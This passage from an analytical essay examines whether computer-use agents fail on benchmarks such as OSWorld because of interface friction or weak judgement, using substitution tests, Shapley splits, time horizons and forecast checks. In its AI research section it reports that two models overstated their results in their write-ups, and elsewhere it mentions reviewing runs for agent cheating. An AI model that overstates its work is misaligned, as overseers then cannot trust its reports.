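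The labels in *GUI vs. CLI* do worse on this kind of test. Zhou and colleagues attributed 94% of the command-line failures they sampled to the commands. But repairing the commands reduced GPT-5.5's failures only from 228 tasks to 135, a net recovery of 41%, even though the repairs were tailored to the benchmark.

Labels can be much more reliable than this. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) studied agents that navigate by sight, following written directions. Correcting the output of the part labelled as faulty repaired 81% to 97% of the failures, depending on the part. Those agents have a few well-defined parts, whereas a computer-use model often looks, plans and chooses coordinates in a single step.

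*CausalFlow* (2026) defines a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement for it, followed by a fresh run of all later steps, leads to success. This definition is clear and easy to test, but it has two weaknesses. The more replacements a researcher tries, the more likely one is to succeed by luck. If a run contains two fatal errors, the run may still fail when either one alone is corrected, and then neither error counts as responsible.

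A run restarted from the middle may also behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The environment's tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the model. The five copies always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

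The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, and a model might have reacted to them in other ways. But a tester who compared the copies only with each other would have thought the restoration was perfect, so testers should compare at least one restored run with the original.

### Supplying a perfect component

*Substitution* tests measure how much an agent improves when someone else handles one part of the work perfectly. An early example is *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024). Its agent, SeeAct, worked in two stages. GPT-4V first looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. It then had to pick the matching element from lists of candidates taken from the page's code.

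SeeAct completed 34 of 90 tasks on live websites (37.8%), and 46 (51.1%) when people picked out the element that GPT-4V had described. Perfect grounding therefore eliminated about a fifth of the failures, but 44 tasks still failed. People may also have understood vague descriptions that no program could have followed, in which case the true effect of grounding is smaller.

The gain from human grounding looks larger when steps are scored individually. On saved copies of web pages, it raised the share of correct steps by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks. But these tests accept only the path that one annotator recorded. By that standard, SeeAct completed 3.3% of whole tasks without a mistake, while on live websites it completed more than ten times as many, so many of the steps marked wrong were probably valid alternatives.

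In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did the reverse and supplied the plan. They gave agents plans of about three steps, based on experts' notes, for 104 tasks on live websites. The best of three small models, GPT-5 nano, completed only 36.4% of the tasks. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that carrying out the plan is the main bottleneck.

"Carrying out the plan", however, involves much more than clicking. A third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and the model often failed to detect this and adjust, which is a failure to check the result. These models also read pages as text, and GPT-5 nano itself judged whether each task had succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, completed only one more of the 176 tasks when given step-by-step instructions.

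One of Aghzal and colleagues' comparisons shows that an interface can change the kind of error a model makes without removing the cause. When the model had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with only 2% when it chose from a numbered list of valid actions. But with the list, the model picked an arbitrary action when it couldn't determine what to do. An annotator would have seen an interface error in the first version and a reasoning error in the second.

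SeeAct failed almost half its tasks with perfect grounding, and GPT-5 nano failed nearly two thirds with a good plan. These results would be compatible even if they came from the same model. Suppose an agent plans correctly on 60% of tasks and operates the program correctly on 50%, and the two are independent. It succeeds on 30%. Perfect operation would add 30 points and a perfect plan would add 20, but both together would add 70. The extra 20 points come from tasks where the agent both plans badly and operates the program badly, so it would still fail them if only one were corrected.

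Researchers can also test one component without letting the agent act. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests whether models understand how a screen changes. In one exercise, a model has to put three screenshots in order. In some cases, one screenshot comes from a different recording than the other two, and the model has to reject it. In the other exercise, the model sees the screen before and after a single action and has to identify the action.

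The best model put all three screenshots in the right order 65.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. In the other exercise, the models' highest F1 scores for recognising actions were 0.96 out of 1 for clicks, about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. F1 falls when a model misses an action or reports one that did not happen. Human reviewers had removed any example with more than one defensible answer, so the screenshots contained enough information to determine the answer.

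These scores are a poor guide to how many tasks an agent fails for this reason. Pillai and colleagues list similar OSWorld scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash (83%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (81.2%), yet Gemini got about 64% of the ordering problems right and Claude about 39%. OSWorld's tasks may rarely depend on the order of past screens, or an agent may make up for the weakness by taking another screenshot. It is also unclear whether this ability counts as interface skill or reasoning, because it includes both spotting a changed pixel, which is part of using the interface, and realising that a file hasn't been saved, which is part of checking the work.

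### Crossing models with interfaces

A crossed test runs every model on every interface, so that researchers can compare the effect of changing one with the effect of changing the other. Zhou and colleagues tested three models both through the screen and with typed commands:

| Model | Screen | Commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 40.1% |
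| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 37.2% |
| Average | 54.7% | 24.6% | |

The averages for the two interfaces differ by 30.1 points, while the averages for the best and worst models differ by less than five points. On these figures, the interface affected the averages about six times as much as the model did.

That ratio depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. These three are leading models of about the same age. GPT-5.5, which they tested only with commands, completed 48.2%, almost 24 points more than GPT-5.4 with the same commands. On the screen, the open model Qwen3.5-27B completed 19.3%, about 40 points less than GPT-5.4. Adding either of these models to the table would have made the choice of model look about as important as the choice of interface.

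The 30.1 points also reflect a change in the whole setup, not just the switch from clicking to typing. The screen agents worked in a loop of screenshots and actions, while the command-line agents ran inside the coding programs Codex (for GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (for the two Claude models), with different instructions. The supplied commands were incomplete, and the rules banned scripts.

Averages can also hide large differences between kinds of work. GPT-5.4 completed 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks on the screen but none with commands. In computer-aided design, it did better with commands (61.2%) than on the screen (46.9%). The same agents would have shown a smaller interface effect on a benchmark with more design tasks and fewer spreadsheet tasks.

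### Why the split depends on the order

GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% on the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 25.2% using commands. Both the model and the interface differ, so dividing the 33.9-point gap between them requires changing one at a time.

If the interface changes first, GPT-5.4's score drops 34.8 points, from 59.1% to 24.3%, and replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude then adds 0.9 points. If the model changes first, the score drops 10.0 points, from 59.1% to 49.1%, and switching to commands then lowers it by another 23.9. The interface therefore accounts for 34.8 points of the gap in one order and 23.9 in the other. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because switching to commands lowers GPT-5.4's score more than Claude's.

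The usual solution is to average over the orders. This gives about 29.4 points for the interface and 4.6 for the model, which add up to the gap apart from rounding. This average is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a version of it to divide responsibility for a failure among an agent's steps.

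The same calculation works for an agent and a person. Write S(A, code) for the agent's success when it can use code, S(P, screen) for people's success on the screen, and so on. Many published comparisons report this gap:

Gap = S(A, code) − S(P, screen)

Averaged over both orders, it splits into:

Interface share = ½ × {[S(A, code) − S(A, screen)] + [S(P, code) − S(P, screen)]}

Agent share = ½ × {[S(A, screen) − S(P, screen)] + [S(A, code) − S(P, code)]}

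The interface share is the average of how much code helps the agent and how much it helps people. The agent share is the agent's average lead over people when both use the same interface. This share does not measure cognitive skill alone, because the same interface can still hinder one side more than the other.

The calculation needs all four scores. With three factors, such as the worker, the interface and the step limit, it needs eight scores and an average over six orders. Averaging treats the factors evenly but hides how much they depend on each other. Readers therefore need the range as well as the average. In this example, the interface effect ranges from 24 to 35 points.

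### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human score

Yutori lists two OSWorld-Verified results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with a limit of 100 steps. The model completed 72.1% of the tasks when working from the screen alone and 81.5% in Pointer, a framework that also lets it run code. People completed 72.36%.

With the Pointer framework, the agent is 9.1 points ahead of people, and without it the agent is 0.3 points behind. The framework therefore accounts for the agent's whole lead when its effect is measured on the agent.

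The other order requires a score for people who can use code, and nobody has tested that. The split depends on how much they would gain:

| People's gain from code | Interface share | Agent share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 9.4 points, the same as the agent's | 9.4 points | −0.3 points |
| 20 points | 14.7 points | −5.6 points |

The people were computer science students, who could presumably have written scripts for some of the tasks they failed. Scripts would not have helped with unclear instructions or wrong stored answers, so a gain of 20 points seems unlikely. But it is uncertain whether the agent share is even positive or negative.

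Calling Pointer's contribution "code" is also a simplification, because a framework may plan, keep notes or check results in its own way, and these features can matter a lot. Yutori lists three frameworks that use Claude Opus 4.5, can run code and make one attempt per task with up to 100 steps. They scored between 66.0% and 76.3%. A fourth framework with the same model but no code scored 67.1%. Some of Pointer's 9.4 points could therefore come from better organisation of the model's work, which is arguably closer to cognitive skill than to interface.

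The human score also dates from before the tasks were repaired. If the students had scored 79% on the repaired version, the agent's lead in Pointer would shrink to 2.5 points, and on the screen the agent would trail them by almost seven points.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, so every score is partly a matter of luck. The usual measure of this is the *standard error*:

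SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of about 360 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Its score on another set of similar tasks would usually be within about twice that, or five points either way.

A difference between two scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone. Claude's deficit of 0.3 points on the screen has a margin of about plus or minus 6.5 points, so the model could be clearly better or clearly worse than the students. Its lead of 9.1 points in Pointer has a margin of about six, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Neither margin accounts for the repaired tasks or the unknown number of students. If only a few students did all the tasks, their individual strengths and weaknesses add more uncertainty.

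The same agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. Yutori gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points for ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5. With that much variation, two single runs would differ by more than three points about one time in six. The table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for agents with only one run, including both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's results, but one run can't show how much a score varies.

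When two agents attempt the same tasks, the best evidence of a difference between them is the number of tasks that only one of them completes. *OntoPlan* (2026), a study of robot planning, reports its results this way for 150 tasks. With one component removed, the full system solved 13 tasks that the reduced system failed, and the reduced system solved 10 that the full system failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a formal planning tool removed instead, the counts were 87 and 1, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

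Pointer's 9.4-point gain corresponds to about 34 tasks. The framework might have gained 34 tasks and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 26. In the second case, it would be causing failures on many tasks, and an agent that used it only where it helped could score higher still. The published totals are consistent with either case.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did the same model work through both interfaces? If not, the comparison can't separate the model from the interface.
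- What else changed along with the interface? Look for differences in the harness, the step or time limit, the number of attempts and the commands available.
- Did people have the same tools as the agent, and the same version of the tasks? How well did they know the software?
- Does the final check accept correct work from both channels?
- If the paper labels the causes of failures, did anyone remove the supposed cause and run the task again, with a plain retry for comparison?
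- If it divides a gap into shares, does it give the result for each order as well as the average?
- How many tasks and runs is the difference based on, and how many tasks did each side complete that the other failed?

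## What follows for forecasts of real-world autonomy?

The same benchmark score can support very different forecasts, depending on why the agent fails. An agent that mostly struggles with awkward software could become much more useful as soon as someone gives it a better tool, while one that mostly misjudges its tasks needs a better model.

Forecasters often start from METR's *time horizon*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. This measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can keep working, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

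METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's results:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has even odds of success. With METR's typical β of 0.6, doubling the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

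METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used nine existing benchmarks to estimate them for other kinds of work. Horizons for programming, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, which test computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, so computer use appeared to be about two years behind the other fields.

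The computer-use figures are much rougher than the software ones. For OSWorld, METR had only each agent's overall score, so it assumed that β was 0.6, as in its software tests. It took people's times from the original paper and divided them by 0.7236, the share of tasks people completed, because times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. This raises the median from 112 seconds to 155.

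The scores also came from a public leaderboard, where developers use whatever harness they like. For its own software tests, METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. Some of the gap between software and computer use may therefore come from METR removing friction only from the software tests.

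Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI mentions a similar calculation for chess, which would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, but nobody could have used that figure to predict when computers would take over office work.

Human time is also a doubtful measure of difficulty when much of it goes to clicking. Filling 400 blank spreadsheet cells by hand takes about 21 minutes, but a script written for 40 cells works just as well for 400. METR avoids part of this problem by not counting work as one long task if it splits easily into independent pieces. Under its rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. OSWorld did not use this rule to choose its tasks.

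### Was clumsy clicking the reason?

METR suggested that poor tooling might explain the short horizons, and cited Xie and colleagues' finding of inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of failed OSWorld runs. But it noted that agents' horizons were also short on WebArena, where they read pages as text and hardly need to aim their clicks.

WebArena is good evidence against blaming mouse control, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of interface friction. When Yang, Liu and colleagues simplified the pages and commands in AgentOccam, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on WebArena rose from 16.5% to 43.1%. If all the tasks were about equally long, METR's formula would give a horizon nearly five times as long. That is a big effect for a change that didn't alter the model, but it is far smaller than a factor of 40 to 100.

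Scores since then offer another test. If clumsiness had been holding back agents that could otherwise handle long tasks, their horizons should have shot up once they learned to click, and the gap with software should have closed. A rough calculation from two of the screen-only scores that Yutori lists, for July 2025 and August 2026, treats every task as taking 155 seconds and gives these horizons:

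| | Score | Horizon if every task can be passed | Horizon if a tenth of the tasks can't be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 1.9 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes | 89 minutes |

The last column corrects for the roughly 10% of tasks in which Epoch AI found serious errors. The correction is probably too large, because some of those errors made tasks easier and developers may have fixed others since. With or without the correction, the horizon doubled every two to four months, which is about as fast as in software or a little faster.

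The software horizon grew quickly too. In May 2026, METR added its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the software horizon was then about 16 hours, it was 11 to 46 times as long as Claude Fable 5's horizon on OSWorld. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5's software horizon was about 60 to 70 times as long as Claude Sonnet 4's on OSWorld. So the gap may have shrunk a lot or only slightly.

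The smaller change seems more likely. Even with the shorter estimates, the formula gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 about a 30% chance of completing a half-hour task. On OSWorld 2.0, they completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but those tasks were meant to be hard, so the comparison isn't exact.

The rise in scores also can't show how much of the improvement came from better clicking, because newer models reason better and some have better harnesses. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic reported its OSWorld score for Claude Mythos 5 with a revised harness.

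### How well did AI 2027 predict OSWorld?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might reach superhuman ability. It came out on 3 April 2025, when OpenAI's Operator had the highest OSWorld score, 38%. In its notes, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% in "mid 2025" and that the leading company would release a model scoring 80% in "early 2026".

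Both dates are approximate. One of the scenario's co-authors explained in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) that the figures referred to the end of each period, so mid 2025 meant the end of August. By the same rule, early 2026 would mean the end of April.

Yutori's copy of the official results has these dates:

| Prediction | Best score by the deadline | First score above the predicted one |
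|---|---|---|
| 65% by the end of August 2025 | 60.8% (CoAct-1) | 69.9% on 4 October 2025 (Agent S3) |
| 80% by the end of April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 80.4% on 20 April 2026 (Holo3) |

Agents were about five weeks late for the first prediction and ten days early for the second. They would be later on a stricter reading, because CoAct-1 and Agent S3 could both run code, and Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task. No agent that used only the screen passed 65% until late December 2025.

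Holo3 is a specialised computer-use model, while the scenario describes a general model from the leading AI company. The closest match in April was GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). That is 1.3 points below 80%, a gap smaller than the standard error of a single run. On 1 July, Coasty CUA v1, which could also run code, became the first general model above 80% in the official results, with 82.8%. Eight days later, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became the first to pass 80% using the screen alone.

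The test had also changed. Kokotajlo and colleagues made their prediction for the original OSWorld, before the repairs of July 2025. One commenter had warned that scores on the original might stop rising at around 70% because its checks assumed that live websites would stay the same. Without the repairs, the 80% prediction could have failed even if agents had improved just as much.

Other forecasters were further off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 60% for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers. The actual score was 72.6%. Epoch AI's own post on time horizons, written when the best score was 42.5%, included a forecast of more than 85% by the end of 2025.

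Checking a forecast early can also mislead. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* appeared in mid-July 2025, when the best score was 45.2%, and suggested that the scenario's milestones might take twice as long as predicted. About three weeks later, CoAct-1 scored 60.8%. Most of that jump can't have come from a new generation of models. The best official results in late July and early August used the repaired tasks, and CoAct-1 could write code in addition to clicking.

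AI 2027's forecasts were more accurate on OSWorld than overall. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's own team estimates that progress on the quantities it had predicted ran at about 65% of the expected pace. The team also judges that the scenario correctly predicted that computer-using agents would struggle to become widely used in 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore forecast the OSWorld score accurately while also expecting slow adoption. They described even the model scoring 80% as a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management.

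### Small errors on long tasks

One reason a high score on short tasks doesn't guarantee autonomy is that errors add up. Suppose each action works with probability p, and a single unrepaired error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n actions is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

If p, the chance that an agent gets each action right, is 0.99, the agent completes 74% of tasks with 30 actions but only 4% of tasks with 318, the average number of steps Claude Opus 4.7 needed on OSWorld 2.0. If p is 0.999, it completes 97% of the shorter tasks and 73% of the longer ones. Making a tenth as many errors therefore looks like a useful improvement on short tasks, but it determines whether the agent is of any use on long ones.

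If each action succeeds independently with probability p, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of ln(0.5) / ln(p) actions. This horizon is 69 actions when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it about ten times as long. A slightly unreliable button or an occasional missed pop-up can therefore shorten the horizon drastically, even if it hardly affects success on short tasks.

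Agents can also notice errors and fix them. If r is the share of errors they repair, the formula becomes:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)]ⁿ

| Errors per action | Share repaired | 30 actions | 318 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 74% | 4% |
| 1% | Half | 86% | 20% |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 97% | 73% |
| 0.1% | None | 97% | 73% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect in the formula as making a tenth as many. An agent that often misclicks can therefore still do well if it checks the result and tries again. But the formula leaves out the extra actions that repairs take, which can push an agent over its step limit. Some errors also can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong person.

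Noticing errors is a cognitive skill, so better judgement can make up for a poor interface. It probably helps less with the agent's own misunderstandings. A missed click usually leaves a visible sign, such as a dialog box that didn't open, but an agent that has misread the instructions may check its work carefully and find that everything matches its mistaken idea of the task.

METR notes that success may depend on getting through a number of steps that grows with task length, and credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out that this implies an exponential curve instead of the one METR fits. For an agent that succeeds on one-hour tasks 50% of the time, the exponential curve predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. In METR's data from early 2025, the 80% level was at about 15 minutes.

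Other results from METR fit the formula badly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors struck at random, it would have had mixed results on almost every task of about two hours. Something about particular tasks makes an agent fail repeatedly, and in a software test without a mouse, that is more likely to be a gap in skill than a slip. Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* are similarly uneven. In one independent run, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 62.7% of the partial credit but completed only 27.3% of the tasks.

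The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how sensitive long tasks are to small errors than for predicting a score.

### What holds agents back?

The same poor result on long tasks can come from friction, from missing access and context, or from weak judgement. Take two agents that each complete 3% of tasks with 318 actions, and suppose neither repairs its errors:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
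| Actions that fail because of the interface | 1% | 0.1% |
| Actions that fail because of bad judgement | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tasks completed now | 3% | 3% |
| Tasks completed with a perfect interface | 73% | 4% |

A and B have indistinguishable scores, so a forecaster who extended the trend of past scores would make the same forecast for both. The forecast for A would be badly wrong as soon as someone fixed its interface.

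**Friction.** If most agents are like A, new *connectors*, which link an agent directly to a program such as a calendar or an accounting system, could make them much more autonomous without any change in the model. This has happened on a smaller scale. GPT-5.5 completed 48.2% of Zhou and colleagues' desktop tasks with the original commands and 69.3% with repaired ones. Under METR's formula, that gain corresponds to a horizon almost three times as long, or about six months of progress if horizons double every four months.

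Jumps of that size may become rarer, because the strongest models now do about as well through the screen as through an API that offers the same operations. Replacing the screen with an API could still produce a large gain where a program is unusually awkward, or where one call replaces hundreds of clicks.

**Access and context.** An agent may also operate every program well but lack access or context that the job requires. Epoch AI's post on time horizons discusses why people still write their own e-mails, although most take far less than an hour and language models write well. It uses examples from its author's inbox. To answer an e-mail about a job, an AI would have needed to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would have needed to know what he and a colleague had said about it in conversation.

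An employer can solve the first kind of problem quite easily by connecting a calendar, providing a login or changing an approval setting. The second kind is much harder, because the employer would have to record conversations that nobody records now and deal with the resulting privacy problems. A more capable model would still have no record of what people had said in a meeting, although it might be better at recognising when it should ask.

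If this is the main limit, the use of agents will lag behind their scores and grow as companies reorganise their work. METR also warns that, because it timed people who were new to each project, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what someone who knows the job well does in a day.

The slow start of computer-using agents in 2025 fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the agents were just unreliable. Revenue is a partial counterexample. People in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion, so customers evidently found uses for AI faster than forecasters expected. However, revenue doesn't show how much of the work AI did on its own, because a chatbot that drafts e-mails for someone to check also brings in money.

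**Judgement.** If agents are mostly like B, neither connectors nor access will help much, because agents will finish more tasks but with wrong results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. An automatic test can pass code that a colleague would send back. Here too, some of the drop could come from missing context, since an agent may not know what its colleagues expect.

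Each explanation probably holds for a different part of the work. On short tasks with complete instructions, friction used to matter a great deal and now matters much less. On long tasks, poor judgement seems to be a bigger obstacle than friction, at least in the records of OSWorld 2.0's failed runs. In a real job, an agent with good judgement still has to find out what everyone else there already knows.

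### AI research as a test

AI research is a useful case for telling friction from judgement. An agent can do most of it by writing code and typing commands in a terminal, which suits a language model well, without having to find small buttons or close pop-ups. If friction were the main thing holding agents back, they should do very well at it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%, even though the experiments cost thousands of dollars. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

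Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of OSWorld's tasks with a mouse and keyboard, so trouble with the screen can't explain its 2%. Overstating the results is also a failure of cognitive skill as defined here, because that skill includes checking the result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

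Both studies are evidence against the idea that better interfaces alone will make agents autonomous. But they cover only one training method and two research questions, and the work is unusually hard. Most human researchers would also fail to match a particular new discovery on demand, and Epoch AI's comparison is with an idea that is known to have worked. An agent that can't invent a training method may still have enough judgement for routine work such as filing expense claims.

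The results may also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better, although they already knew of the human method. Even with that knowledge, they did not fully solve the task, so they evidently still had something to work out that a connector could not have supplied.

### Risk assessments and economic forecasts

People who assess risks and people who forecast the economy need different tests of the same agent.

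A risk assessment should measure what an agent could do if someone gave it every advantage. Anyone who wants to misuse an agent can write a connector, hand over passwords, raise the step limit and turn off approval requests, and the developer may make some of these changes in an ordinary product update. An agent looks harmless in a test if it fails a dangerous task because a pop-up covers a button. The same model may complete the task a month later through an API, which is why Agent A, with its 3%, is the case to worry about.

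METR's procedure for software tasks is a reasonable template for such a test. METR chooses the harness that suits the model and fixes irrelevant failures before the main test. It then runs each task six times and checks whether the agent had enough tokens. It also has people review runs in which the agent may have cheated, so that an easier interface doesn't give the agent credit for work it didn't do.

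Testers who remove friction should take care not to provide the solution as well. Zhou and colleagues' repaired commands, for example, were based on the benchmark's own checks and may have contained hints about what to do. To test whether an agent could plan a harmful task, testers can give it working accounts and reliable tools, but the agent has to come up with the plan itself.

Blocks and approval steps should count as protection only if they would stop someone trying to get around them. A bank's identity check might do that, but a prompt that the user can switch off would not.

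A forecast of economic use should include interface friction, because employers care whether an agent can do the job with the company's own software and permissions, and how much time employees will spend checking its work. Employers also usually need more than 50% reliability, and Epoch AI points out that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more. In early 2025, the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability. If the odds of failure rise in proportion to the length of the task, as Epoch AI assumes, the horizon falls to about three minutes at 95% and less than one minute at 99%. These figures are rough, because METR has too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

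People aren't perfectly reliable either. The professionals METR hired completed only about half of the tasks that take an hour. But according to Epoch AI, many of them gave up early or guessed because of how METR paid them, so an employee with a reason to finish would presumably do better.

Forecasters also have to estimate how quickly interface friction will disappear, which depends on money as well as technology. A company that processes a million invoices a year has good reason to pay for a connector, while a shop that processes fifty may never bother. The same agent could therefore take over invoice processing at the company years before it does at the shop.

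The most useful evidence for both forecasting and risk assessment would be two results for the same agent on the same jobs, one in the company's systems as they are and one with full access and well-made tools. If an agent completed 30% of the jobs in the first test and 70% in the second, a forecaster should expect about 30% this year and a sharp rise at any company that improves its systems, while a risk assessor should plan for 70% now.
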